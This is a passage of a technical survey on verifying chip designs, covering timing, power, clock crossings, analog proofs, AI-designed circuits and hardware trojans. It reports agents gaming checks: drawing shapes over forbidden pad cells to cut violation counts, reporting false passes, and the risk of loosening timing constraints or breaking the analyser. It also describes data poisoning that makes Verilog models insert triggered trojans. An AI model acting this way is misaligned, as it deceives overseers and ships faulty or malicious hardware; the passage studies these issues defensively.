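```
setup:   t_reg + t_logic + t_setup  ≤  T + skew       (slowest delays)
hold:    t_reg + t_logic            ≥  t_hold + skew  (fastest delays)
```

T is the clock period, t_reg is the time the sending register takes to produce its new value, and skew is how much later the clock reaches the receiving register than the sending one. Take a path with a period of 1,000 picoseconds (ps), no skew, a register delay of 60 ps, a logic delay of 880 ps and a setup time of 40 ps:

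```
normal supply:     60 + 880 + 40  =    980 ps     20 ps to spare
logic 5% slower:   60 + 924 + 40  =  1,024 ps     24 ps short
```

A path's slack is how much earlier its signal arrives than the receiving register requires. A dip in the supply voltage that slows the logic by 5% can make the slack negative, and the register may then load the wrong value. The equivalence proof does not detect this because the dip does not change the netlist.

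A slower clock can fix a setup failure but not a hold failure, because the hold condition doesn't depend on the clock period. Suppose two neighbouring registers have almost no logic between them, the hold time is 15 ps and the skew is 40 ps. A new value must then arrive at least 55 ps after the clock edge. If it arrives after 50 ps, it is 5 ps too early, and the chip fails at any clock rate. Layout software repairs such paths by inserting buffers, which delay a signal without changing its value. Because a buffer is logically equivalent to a wire, a program could remove these buffers to save space and the design would still pass an equivalence check, even though the chip would fail.

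Timing analysis depends on delay figures and margins that somebody has to supply. Gate delays come from a library that lists them for particular voltages, temperatures and manufacturing conditions. Wire delays come from each wire's calculated resistance and capacitance. Engineers also add margins because transistors on the same chip vary. One test question in *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets the margin for slow data paths at 8.1%. Applying that margin to the register and logic delays above would turn 20 ps to spare into a shortfall of 56 ps.

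The analysis also includes paths that don't matter. A register that selects an operating mode might change only once, at start-up, and then have thousands of cycles to settle. An engineer can tell the tool to ignore its paths:

```tcl
set_false_path -from [get_cells mode_reg]
```

The tool does not check whether this is true. If later software switches modes while the chip is running, a signal may arrive late on a path that nobody analysed.

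### Equivalent designs that miss the clock

*TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents can make a correct but slow design fast enough. Each of the 30 tasks gives the agent RTL that fails its setup checks after layout, and the timing reports. The agent can run an equivalence check and a limited number of timing estimates on the netlist, but not the layout software, which real projects usually ration. If its submission passes the interface, function and latency checks, the evaluator lays it out and analyses the timing.

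The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, met the required clock speed on 16 tasks, and no agent met it on seven. Newer models would probably do better. Designs that seemed fast enough before layout were often too slow afterwards, partly because wire lengths are unknown until the gates are placed.

In one 8-bit multiplier, the original design added four partial sums in one clock cycle. Agents that kept this structure missed the timing target, the worst by 1.73 nanoseconds. The successful agent moved the registers into the middle of the addition, so the circuit stored two smaller sums and combined them in the next stage. This change is retiming, so an acceptance check would need sequential equivalence checking to approve it.

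A layout can pass its design-rule checks and still miss its timing target. In *CLOSER-Bench*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three designs through OpenROAD, an open-source layout program. None of the layouts had routing-rule violations, but only the processor met its timing target, with 5.44 nanoseconds to spare. A tiny arithmetic circuit missed its target by 1.46 nanoseconds, and a design with nearly half a million cells missed by 0.04 nanoseconds.

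### Voltage drop and wear

Power reaches the gates through a grid of metal wires, which have resistance. If a block draws 0.5 amperes through 0.07 ohms, the voltage drops by 35 millivolts, or 5% of a 0.7-volt supply. That can easily slow the logic by 5%, which was enough to make the path above fail. Engineers can add more metal to the grid, but this leaves less space for signal wires.

To predict the drop, the tool needs to know how much current each block draws. Most of it comes from signals switching between 0 and 1, which consumes power of roughly:

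```
P = α × C × V² × f
```

C is the capacitance of the wires and gates, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the activity, a measure of how often the signals switch. The layout determines C, but α depends on the software that the chip will run. Engineers estimate α from simulations of typical programs or assume a value. If a later program doubles α, it also roughly doubles the current and the voltage drop, and a path that passed timing analysis may fail.

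Equivalence checking doesn't limit power. In Wang and colleagues' results, two agents each produced a 32-bit divider that passed the functional checks and met the clock target, but the estimated power was 12.1 milliwatts for one and 306 milliwatts for the other.

Current also wears wires out through electromigration, in which moving electrons gradually push metal atoms along a wire until it breaks or bulges into a neighbour. Signoff tools compare the current density in each wire with a limit from the factory. In the usual model, doubling the current density cuts a wire's expected life to about a quarter, so an activity estimate that is too low can hide this fault as well. Testing the new chip won't reveal the fault, because the wire is still intact.

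### Signals between unrelated clocks

Many chips have several clocks with no fixed relation to each other, for instance one for the processor and one for a network port. A signal that passes between them can change at any moment relative to the receiving clock, so it will eventually change within the receiving register's setup and hold window. The register may then stay between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time before settling, a condition called metastability.

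The usual remedy is to put a second register directly after the first, so that the first has most of a clock cycle to settle. The failure rate falls exponentially with the settling time t:

```
failures per second = W × f_clock × f_data × e^(−t/τ)
```

W and τ depend on the register. Suppose both are 20 ps, the clock runs at 1 GHz, and the signal changes 100 million times a second. If the receiving register fed the 1,000-ps path above, it would have 20 ps to settle, and the crossing would fail about 740,000 times a second. If it instead fed a second register directly, it would have 900 ps to settle, and the crossing would fail about once in 550,000 years.

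Ordinary equivalence checking can't detect that a synchronizer between two clock domains is missing its second register, because if the RTL lacks the register, the netlist does too, and the two match. Timing analysis also misses the fault. The offset between the clocks keeps changing, so no fixed setup condition applies, and engineers normally tell the tool to ignore paths between the two domains.

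A change that makes a crossing unsafe can even pass an equivalence check. Of the two equivalent selectors compared earlier, f = ab + a'c can flicker when a changes, but g = ab + a'c + bc can't. Within one clock domain (the part of a chip that shares a clock), the flicker ends harmlessly before the next clock edge. If a register on another clock reads the output, it may store the wrong value. An optimiser that replaced g with f would save gates and pass the equivalence check, but introduce a rare error.

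Multi-bit numbers need extra care when they pass between clocks. When a three-bit counter goes from 011 to 100, all three bits change, and a register bank on another clock could read any of the eight possible values. Designers often use Gray code, in which only one bit changes at each step, so the register bank reads either the old number or the new one.

Clock-domain-crossing tools search for signals that lack a second synchronizing register, logic that could glitch, and groups of bits that cross between clock domains together. They rely on the engineer to declare which clocks are related. Wang and colleagues left clock crossings and hold failures out of their benchmark, so a design that meets its clock target there could still fail in either way.

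### Judging layouts made by agents

Signoff tools examine the layout file, so the same checks apply whoever or whatever produced it. Hsu's agent, for example, took two RISC-V cores to layouts on the older SkyWater 130-nanometre process that ran at 100 MHz and passed DRC. Zhou and colleagues combine the checks into a single condition for accepting a design:

```
G = G_func × G_lec × G_gls × G_sta × G_route × G_drc × G_lvs
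```

The factors cover functional tests, equivalence, gate-level simulation, timing, routing, DRC and LVS, and each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One failure makes the product zero, so an agent can't make up for a short circuit with a faster clock.

Dai and Mohammadi tested the principle on analog layouts with six models of very different ability. The cheapest model fixed only one layout in 11 attempts on its own. But none of the layouts accepted over 182 runs failed its required checks, because acceptance depended on signoff checks rerun after the edits, not on the models' judgment. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between attempting a repair and completing it. Their best agent cleared 95% of artificial DRC violations but only 55% of those from real layout runs.

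This protection works only if the checks cover what matters. In an extension of their experiment, Dai and Mohammadi asked agents to remove more DRC violations, including some around the chip's connection pads. The pads were finished cells that the factory had already qualified, and nobody was supposed to modify them. Six of the first seven configurations drew shapes over them. One covered the area with two enormous blocks, which cut the violations of one rule from 122 to 20.

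The researchers then banned such overlaps and stopped requiring agents to satisfy that rule. The agents made no more edits of this kind, but none of them cleared the remaining high-voltage violations. The overlaps had lowered the violation count, but the agents had no legitimate way to finish the task because their commands didn't let them move components, which is how people had cleared the violations.

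No comparable case of an agent loosening a timing constraint seems to have been documented, but Liu and colleagues' speed tasks make it possible by letting agents edit the constraint file. An agent could mark the slowest path as a false path and appear to have produced a faster circuit. The functional test couldn't detect the change because it compares simulated outputs.

Some evaluators guard against this. Zhou and colleagues rebuild each design with clean scripts and look for paths that no constraint covers. *PACT* (2026), which describes a system for speeding up finished FPGA designs, measures every result under the original constraints, so a temporary change to the clock can't count as progress. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns that an agent may fit its design to the evaluator if it sees the output of every evaluation, and recommends separating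 the feedback used for repairs from the final score.

Agents now edit the layout software too. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) describes a system that plans changes to OpenROAD's code, compiles the modified version and measures the layouts it produces. OpenROAD includes a timing analyser as well as layout tools, so an agent with access to all the code could improve its score by breaking the analyser. The final measurement should use an unmodified copy of the analyser or another supplier's tool.

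### AlphaChip and the difference between legal and good

A layout that passes signoff may still be larger or slower than necessary, or use more power. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites an agent that redrew 17 complex cells in a 2-nanometre process. All its layouts passed DRC and LVS, and some were up to 19.4% smaller than the originals, which presumably also passed.

The best-known dispute over machine-made layouts is about quality in this sense. Google's AlphaChip places macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, one at a time on an empty grid. During training, it receives a reward based on estimates of wire length, density and congestion. Conventional software then places the remaining gates and routes the wires. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, three generations of Google's TPU chips and its Axion processors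 use the system's layouts. These layouts almost certainly passed signoff, since Google manufactured the chips.

Google reports that AlphaChip's layouts for its TPUs had shorter wires on average than its engineers' layouts. Shorter wires usually help, but they don't establish that the layouts are "superhuman", as Google calls them. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists ease of routing, power delivery and electrical behaviour among the other things that determine a placement's quality.

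In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues compared finished layouts instead of estimates. They ran placements from AlphaChip, human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method, through the same commercial layout program and measured speed, power and area after routing. They conclude that human experts and annealing still did better than AlphaChip, with far less computing.

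Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, rejected an earlier version of this study, objecting that it had not pre-trained the system on other designs, had used far too little computing, had stopped training too early and had used unrepresentative test cases. The revised study addresses much of this by using Google's pre-trained release, about ten times as many data-collection processes as before, twice the suggested number of training rounds and 7-nanometre test cases.

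The revised study is good evidence about public designs, but it can't show how AlphaChip performs on TPU blocks. *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* states that Google withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its original results, and Cheng and colleagues say that the data and code were still not fully available in November 2025. Signoff can't show this either, because it tests each layout against fixed limits rather than against the layout another method would have produced.

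## Analog and mixed-signal circuits

An analog circuit, such as an amplifier or a radio receiver, carries information in the exact voltage, whereas a digital circuit tolerates small changes in voltage as long as the signal still reads as 0 or 1. Most large chips are mixed-signal, meaning they contain both kinds of circuit, and even a digital processor usually needs an analog circuit to generate its clock. The proof methods for digital logic depend on a finite number of states, but an analog voltage can take any value within a range.

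### What correctness means for a voltage

Differential equations describe an analog circuit by giving the rate at which each voltage changes. One of the simplest describes a capacitor C charging through a resistor R towards 1 volt:

```
dv/dt = (1 − v) / (R × C)          v(t) = 1 − e^(−t/RC)
```

If RC is 1 nanosecond (ns), the voltage comes within 0.1% of its final value after 6.9 ns, but it never reaches exactly 1 volt. A specification therefore sets a tolerance and a time limit, such as "within 0.1% after 7 ns", instead of requiring an exact value. If manufacturing makes R 10% too high, settling takes 7.6 ns and the circuit fails the specification.

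Transistors make a circuit's equations nonlinear, so engineers can rarely solve them exactly. An amplifier's specification may limit its gain, noise and offset, the error in its output when the input is zero. Improving one of these often makes another worse. *Analog and Mixed Signal Verification*, by Jones of the chip company Rambus, describes the work as an optimisation problem in which correctness is much harder to measure than in digital logic.

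### Corners and random samples

Engineers check analog circuits mainly with SPICE, a simulator from the 1970s. Each run solves the circuit's equations numerically for one set of component values, inputs and starting voltages. According to Jones, simulating a circuit's behaviour over time can take days or weeks.

Engineers repeat the simulations at "corners", which are extreme combinations of manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature. In the slow-fast process corner, for example, one type of transistor is slow and the other is fast. Five process corners, three voltages and three temperatures give 45 combinations. Simulating these covers the conditions between them only if the worst case lies at an extreme. It may not, since a common type of voltage reference has its highest output near the middle of its temperature range.

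Neighbouring transistors also differ from each other at random. Monte Carlo simulation handles this by drawing new component values for every run. If a circuit's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

A thousand runs without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 0.3%. That still allows up to 3,000 faulty circuits in a million. If a chip contained 100 copies of the circuit and they failed independently, up to 26% of chips could have a faulty one. Supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, or nearly six years at a minute each.

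The bound fails if a program uses the same runs to choose the design. Suppose it generates 1,000 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 0.5%, and tests each in 1,000 runs. About seven will pass every run by luck. The engineer must test the chosen design again on new samples.

Monte Carlo runs also cover only the conditions they vary. If every run starts from the same voltages, adding more runs will not reveal that a circuit fails to start from other voltages.

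### An oscillator that may not start

Rambus engineers offered researchers a small circuit with this risk. An inverter outputs the opposite of its input. Three inverters in a ring cannot settle, so they oscillate, but four can settle at 0, 1, 0, 1. The Rambus circuit uses an even ring anyway to produce evenly spaced pairs of opposite signals.

The smallest version has four forward inverters in a ring and four cross-coupling inverters that connect opposite points in pairs. If the forward inverters are much stronger, the ring settles. If the cross-coupling inverters are much stronger, each pair becomes a memory cell and holds its value. When neither set is much stronger, the two counteract each other and the circuit oscillates.

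*Oscillator Verification with Probability One* (Yan and Greenstreet, 2012) reports that real chips have failed to start despite extensive simulation. *Stable Equilibrium State Analysis of the Differential Ring Oscillator* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2011) describes one such chip, a four-stage oscillator that locked up. A three-stage version and a four-stage version with a start-up circuit both worked.

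An early analysis searched for resting states, where every voltage stops changing, and tested their stability. None was stable when the ratio of cross-coupling to forward inverter size was between 0.625 and 2.25. This rules out the circuit coming to rest, but it could still oscillate in the wrong way.

### Following every starting voltage at once

Reachability analysis follows a set of starting voltages through time. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the tool encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box. If the enclosure never touches a bad state, the circuit cannot reach one from any of those starting voltages.

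The enclosure can grow much faster than the set inside it. For example, when two voltages trace a circle, a tool might draw a new upright box after every eighth of a turn. Each new box is √2 times as wide as the last, because it must contain a square rotated by 45 degrees. After one full turn the box is 16 times as wide, although the real set hasn't grown. Better tools use closer-fitting shapes, but *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification* notes that the excess can still prevent proofs about more complex circuits.

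Yan and Greenstreet estimated that tracking the two-stage Rambus oscillator from all its starting voltages, divided into 65,536 boxes, would take at least 450 days. They also proved that no oscillator can start oscillating from every initial state. In the Rambus oscillator, if the inverters are identical and the two voltages in each pair start exactly equal, those voltages stay equal and the circuit settles at a balance point.

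They therefore proved that the oscillator starts with probability one:

1. From any starting voltages, the average voltage of each pair approaches a fixed value. This leaves 0.45% of the original space to examine, and the tool can follow two voltage differences instead of four voltages.
2. Near the balance point, neighbouring states move apart exponentially. The states that stay trapped there form a set with no volume, so random starting voltages have zero probability of landing in it.
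3. From everywhere else, reachability analysis shows that the circuit converges to the same repeating cycle.

This reduced the work to minutes and verified the oscillator for size ratios from about 0.67 to 2.0, although the researchers checked the second step at closely spaced ratios rather than continuously. Between 2.0 and 2.25 the method fails, probably because its enclosures are too loose. Larger rings may have other modes of oscillation, which the proof doesn't cover.

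*Verifying Inevitability of Oscillation in Ring Oscillators Using the Deductive SOS-QE Approach* (Ul Asad and Jones, 2016) proves a similar result by finding polynomials that act like a measure of energy, instead of following the voltages through time. One polynomial is zero on the failing states, positive elsewhere nearby, and always rising as the circuit runs, so the circuit must move away from the balance point. A numerical program took about three hours to find the polynomials, and an exact algebra program confirmed them in seconds.

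Ul Asad and Jones object that reachability analysis covers only a limited time. This objection is weak against the earlier proof, because if every state in a set leads back into that set after one cycle, the circuit will keep cycling forever. Both proofs apply only to equations fitted to simulated transistors, not to the transistors themselves.

### Other formal methods and where they stop

Some methods extend SAT solvers to real numbers, an approach called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Jones describes a Cadence project, iSPICE, that uses simulation to bound each transistor's behaviour with intervals, then uses a solver to analyse the whole circuit. Ul Asad, Jones and Surre added differential equations to check an oscillator's frequency, but they used only bounded model checking.

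Another approach divides each voltage's range into steps and treats each combination of steps as a digital state. With 100 steps per voltage, four voltages give 100 million states and eight give 10^16. The practical limit is about four continuous variables, according to *Formal Verification of Phase-Locked Loops Using Reachability Analysis and Continuization* by Althoff, Rajhans and colleagues.

Statistical model checking avoids this growth by testing a formal property on random simulations, but it gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) describes an analog-to-digital converter for which this method checked 24,000-sample signals in seconds, while a reachability method took hours to check signals of at most 31 samples.

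Engineers can also compare two analog designs by checking that the largest difference between their outputs is within a tolerance. As with don't-care conditions, approved changes can add up over a chain of rewrites. After 50 rewrites that each stay within 1 millivolt of the previous version, an amplifier's output can differ from the original's by up to 50 millivolts.

Rambus engineers have argued that analog designers already have a formal method, because a standard SPICE frequency analysis completely describes a circuit that behaves linearly around its normal operating voltages. But the analysis doesn't prove that the circuit ever reaches those voltages, which was the problem with the oscillator.

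### Simplified models of analog blocks

Many serious faults involve both the analog and digital parts of a chip. A phase-locked loop (PLL), for example, makes a fast clock that stays synchronized with a slower reference. Jones lists PLLs that didn't start, locked to the wrong frequency or wavered around the right one, and says simulation had missed each kind of failure. These faults can occur even when every component works on its own.

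A mixed simulation can run the digital part in Verilog and the analog part in SPICE, but it is very slow. Teams therefore often replace the analog block with a simplified model. This one uses real numbers to describe an amplifier with a gain of 4 and a 1.2-volt supply, for inputs of zero or more:

```verilog
module amp (input var real vin, output real vout);
  assign vout = (4.0 * vin > 1.2) ? 1.2 : 4.0 * vin;
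endmodule
```

The amplifier model responds instantly. If the real amplifier needs 7 ns to settle and the digital logic reads its output after 2 ns, the simulation passes but the chip fails. A proof about the digital logic would also miss this failure if it relied on the same model.

A safer model includes every behaviour that the real circuit could have. Althoff and colleagues used ranges instead of fixed values for some parameters of a 27-gigahertz PLL, then proved that it always locks, reaching a small locked region within 1,845 cycles of the reference clock. The slowest of 30 random simulations took 1,271 cycles, so the model's true worst case lies between the two.

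This proof applies to a real PLL only if the ranges cover everything the transistors do. Althoff and colleagues say that the methods for establishing this are typically only "semi-formal". Their model also left out the limits on some of the circuits that drive the voltages, so its calculated voltages reached 10 volts, far above normal for a 32-nanometre chip.

### Analog circuits designed by AI

Researchers mainly use SPICE to evaluate AI-designed analog circuits too, but they differ widely on what counts as a success. *AaLLM* (2026) reports that all its generated amplifiers were electrically valid, meaning only that the simulation converged and the gain in decibels was positive. *AnalogToBi* (2026) describes a system that aims for electrically valid circuits without evaluating how they operate, although its developers simulated some hand-picked examples.

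*SAFTAC* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which the simulated circuit must meet every target. Its 8-billion-parameter model writes the circuit, and an optimiser chooses the component sizes. The model succeeded in 71.4% of single attempts, and in 78.2% when it could revise a failed design once. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model tested, scored 55.5% and 70.4%. Rewarding the model during training for meeting only some of the targets reduced its single-attempt score to 61.8%.

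The test circuits were small. The 8,626 tasks in the full dataset came from only 114 distinct circuits, so the model may have trained on many of the test circuits, but with different targets. On five circuit types that were not in its training data, its success rate with a revision ranged from 3.1% to 58.6%.

*AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa et al., 2026) tested newer models on moving existing designs to another manufacturing process, sometimes with a lower supply voltage. It included four physically impossible tasks among its 54 to test whether the models would notice.

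| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1.8-volt supply, single attempts | 53% | 40% |
| Supply reduced to 1.2 volts, single attempts | 33% | 25% |
| All possible tasks, up to three attempts with simulation results | 52% | 56% |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 10 of 12 attempts | 2 of 12 attempts |

The 1.2-volt row excludes tasks with harder targets, which the models rarely met without feedback. In one task, an amplifier with five stacked transistors no longer had enough voltage to work. Claude Opus 5.5 replaced it with a different type of amplifier that met every limit. There was no equivalence check, so the replacement could be checked only against the listed limits.

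The pass rates probably overstate how many designs would work once manufactured. Rajabi and colleagues checked their own reference designs at five process corners but simulated the models' designs only at the typical corner.

Agents can also design larger analog blocks. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) reports that an agent designed an 11-bit analog-to-digital converter that met its specification in simulations that included the layout's resistance and capacitance. When the agent had an earlier design to work from, it reached signoff without human help. But agents sometimes reported false passes, so Yoshioka considers it essential that verification be independent of the design agent.

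A few AI-generated designs have been built as well as simulated. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent*, manufactured and tested a 28-nanometre chip with an agent-generated input/output ring, the band of connection cells around a chip's edge. The ring is mostly an arrangement of existing cells, not a new analog circuit. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, describes more ambitious radio circuits from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton and reports that prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

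No AI-generated analog design with a formal proof seems to have been published. Measurements on real chips include effects that a simulation may omit, but there are usually only a few prototypes to measure. Even if ten randomly chosen chips all worked, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 26%.

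## Hardware trojans and information leaks

Most of the checks described so far are meant to find mistakes, but a hardware trojan is logic that somebody added on purpose to do harm. It usually has a trigger (the rare condition that activates it) and a payload (the harm it then does). *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts payloads into four types: changing what the circuit computes, leaking information, disabling the circuit, and degrading its performance.

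The studies below use trojans and poisoned models made for experiments, so their results show how well attacks and defences work in the laboratory, but not how often anyone has attacked a real chip.

### Where a trojan can enter

An equivalence check can expose a trojan only if someone added it after the reference design was made. The table shows what the check can establish for each way a trojan can enter a design.

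| Entry point | Possible source | What an equivalence check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or prompt | Whoever supplies the model or the text it reads | Nothing if the model writes RTL from prose; unchanged function if it rewrites a trusted design |
| RTL | An employee or AI agent | The edited RTL matches the approved version |
| Purchased block | The supplier | The netlist matches the supplied RTL, including any trojan in it |
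| Design tool | A compromised synthesis program | The netlist matches the RTL |
| Test logic | An outside contractor | The circuit is unchanged while test mode is off |
| Layout | A contractor or layout program | The circuit extracted from the layout matches the RTL |
| Foundry | The manufacturer | Nothing, because the check compares only files |

Purchased blocks are a particular problem because the buyer rarely has a clean version to compare them with. Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* that a large chip usually contains tens of blocks, many from outside suppliers. Chip companies also often hire specialists to add test logic, who then have access to the whole design. The original RTL has no test mode, so an equivalence check has to assume that test mode is off. It therefore misses trojans that act only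 when test mode is on, as at least one published benchmark trojan does. Detecting trojans added at the foundry requires tests on the finished chips.

### One input in 2^64

When a clean reference exists, a rare trigger does little to hide a trojan from an equivalence proof. Suppose the reference copies a 64-bit input to its output, and a second circuit does the same except that it inverts the lowest bit for one particular input. A random test has a 2^−64 chance of choosing that input, so at a billion tests a second, finding it would take about 585 years on average.

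If a trojan changes a circuit's output for only one 64-bit input, an equivalence checker builds a miter whose output is 1 only for that input. Setting the miter's output to 1 fixes all 64 input bits, so the solver finds the counterexample almost immediately. If the trigger depends on past events, the modified circuit needs extra registers to record them, so the engineer needs a sequential check.

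That sequential check must be a full proof. Nahiyan and colleagues used a bounded check to find a trojan in a public benchmark, but when they delayed the payload by about a million clock cycles, the same tool no longer found the trojan.

Even a full proof misses a trojan payload that acts only where the reference does not specify the output, unless the engineer has fixed those outputs beforehand. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a SAT-based method designed for trojans in unspecified behaviour.

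### Leaks that equivalence checking accepts

A circuit without a trojan can also reveal a secret through a side channel, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. Suppose a circuit compares an 8-byte password with a guess, one byte per clock cycle, and stops at the first mismatch. Someone who measures the time can work out the password one byte at a time, in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses instead of up to 2^64. A netlist that reproduces this behaviour exactly is equivalent to its RTL and has the same leak.

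An equivalent rewrite can create a leak. To protect a secret bit k from power measurements, designers often use masking, which stores k as two separate bits, r and k ⊕ r, where r is random. Each bit is 1 half the time, whatever k is, so neither reveals k by itself. An optimiser might find a smaller circuit that combines the two early and puts k itself on a wire. The outputs would be the same, so the equivalence check would pass, but the masking would no longer protect k. An AI system rewarded for reducing area could make this change without intending harm.

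Some trojans exploit the same gap. In several designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of benchmark trojans, the payload makes the chip's power consumption depend on the encryption key without changing the encrypted output. A checker may list the added registers as unmatched, but legitimate optimisation also adds and removes registers, so an engineer might ignore the warning.

### Non-interference

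A property that rules out leaks has to describe whether a secret influences an output, not just compare their values. Nahiyan and colleagues show the problem with an earlier method that looked for the value of a secret bit, or its inverse, at an output. On a tiny benchmark circuit, the method reported a leak between an unconnected input and output because the other inputs could make the two values match.

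Non-interference avoids this error by requiring that changing the secret never changes what an observer can see. For a circuit f with public inputs p and secret inputs s, the condition is:

```
for all p, s and s′:    f(p, s) = f(p, s′)
```

A tool checks this property by joining two copies of the design in a miter, giving them the same public inputs, and letting their secrets differ. For the password circuit, the secret is the stored password and the observation is the clock cycle in which the comparison ends. The solver quickly finds two passwords for which the same guess takes different times. If the designer makes the circuit always compare all eight bytes, the property holds. The check doesn't need a reference design, so it can expose leaks that were in the original RTL.

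*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) applies this idea to whole processors. The two copies start in the same state except for secret data in protected memory, and the tool tries to prove that this difference never affects a program's results. Secrets may legitimately enter the processor's internal buffers, so *VeriCHERI* (2024) distinguishes secrets that stay there from those that reach state visible to an attacker. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) extends the approach to timing leaks in microcontrollers.

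These proofs take a lot of computation because the tool must analyse two processors and find the facts that show they stay in step. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to propose such facts, for example that corresponding counters in the two copies are always equal. The model could also propose a simple summary of a complicated block. A conventional prover then had to prove each proposal, as it does with helper assertions. The system also inserted a deliberate leak to confirm that the check failed.

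All nine test designs passed. For two of them, including a property of the Ibex processor, the prover alone ran for 12 hours without an answer, but with the model's proposals it finished in 56 and 14 seconds. The largest speed-up among the others was about 600-fold, for a masked adder. These times exclude the model's running time, which averaged about 25 seconds per attempt, with one to four attempts per design.

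A non-interference check can only find leaks from what the engineer defines as secret to what the engineer defines as observable. An encrypted output has to depend on the key, so the engineer must exempt it from the check, and a trojan that leaks the key through that output can then pass. A trojan that leaks the key through its power consumption also passes if only the chip's outputs are defined as observable.

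### Tracking information with extra bits

Information-flow tracking can do a similar job with one copy of the design. It adds a "taint" bit to every signal and sets that bit to 1 if the secret might have influenced the signal. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) distinguishes explicit flows, where an assignment copies data, from implicit flows, where a secret determines which assignment runs. Tracking must cover both, because the password circuit's stopping time depends on a condition.

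For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output y, a tool can calculate y's taint bit in two ways:

```
simple:    y_t = a_t OR b_t
precise:   y_t = (a_t AND b_t) OR (a_t AND b) OR (a AND b_t)
```

If a is secret and b is a public 0, the output y is 0 whatever a is. The simple rule still marks y as tainted, which is a false alarm, while the precise rule doesn't.

Precise rules for individual gates don't remove every false alarm. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, give an example with a secret c and a public d:

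```
a = c AND d        b = (NOT c) AND d        y = a AND b
```

The output is always 0 because a and b can't both be 1. But when d is 1, c affects both a and b, so even the precise rule marks y as tainted.

More precise tracking also slows simulation. On a processor with 136,000 cells, the precise tool CellIFT made the design nearly six times as large and made simulation take about 144 times as long. Fan and colleagues start with simple tracking rules and make them more precise only where they cause false alarms. Across six RISC-V cores, this reduced the average slowdown from about 35-fold to 1.8-fold, with no more false alarms than CellIFT. Tracking in simulation still covers only the runs that engineers simulate.

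### Looking for trojans without a clean design

Another approach is to search for logic that the circuit doesn't seem to need. Unused circuit identification flags logic that never affects an output during tests. FANCI flags wires with very little influence on outputs, and VeriTrust flags signals that don't depend on the circuit's normal inputs. These searches can direct a reviewer to suspicious code, but they can't show that a design is free of trojans. Duque Antón and colleagues cite published trojans that evade each of the three methods.

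Nahiyan and colleagues instead adapted software that normally generates tests for manufacturing faults. They treated a bit of the secret key as a fault and used the software to find where on the chip that fault could be observed. If the key reached a register that didn't feed the encrypted output, they reported a leak. To find leaks through the output itself, they looked for paths with suspiciously few gates. The method found unauthorised observation points in all 12 key-leaking designs they list, including the version with the million-cycle delay. Each analysis took between 1.5 seconds and about six minutes.

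Duque Antón and colleagues used a two-copy proof on accelerators whose result depends only on the current input, such as most encryption circuits. Both copies receive the same inputs, but each may start in any state. If a trojan's trigger depends on past inputs, the solver can choose starting states that make the trojan active in one copy and dormant in the other. The tool compares internal registers as well as outputs, so it can also detect logic that leaks information through power consumption. A final check lists any registers that the inputs can't affect, in case a trojan doesn't depend on the inputs at all.

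The method caught all 28 Trust-Hub trojans it was designed for. Failed proofs exposed 27 of them, and the final check caught the other. Each property took one to three seconds to check. The clean AES encryption circuits produced no false alarms, and the clean RSA circuits produced two, which the researchers resolved.

The set excluded three trojans whose triggers depend only on the current input. Both copies would receive such a trigger at the same moment and behave alike, so the comparison would find no difference. Processors are also harder to check, because their results legitimately depend on earlier instructions. Duque Antón and colleagues left processors to future work.

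### Models trained to write trojans

An attacker who can influence a model's training data could make the model itself insert trojans. *RTL-Breaker* (2024), an early demonstration, trained a Verilog model partly on poisoned examples, so that certain features in a request led to faulty or malicious code.

A model trained on poisoned data can look normal in tests. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of the training data for three models with about 7 billion parameters each. When requests contained the trigger, the models inserted a trojan about 89% of the time on VerilogEval and 93% on ResBench. The inserted logic didn't affect the circuits' outputs, and scores on ordinary testbenches barely changed. One model passed 41.7% of VerilogEval tasks after clean training and 44–47% after poisoning. An equivalence check that compares only outputs would also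 have accepted these trojans.

Heavier poisoning was easier to notice. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) trained four models on 8,000 trojaned examples and 2,000 clean ones, and the models' VerilogEval scores fell sharply. It then retrained each model on a small trusted dataset, using a clean model as a guide.

| Model | VerilogEval before poisoning | After poisoning | Attack success | Attack success after retraining |
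|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.1% | 19.2% | 91% | 16–32% |
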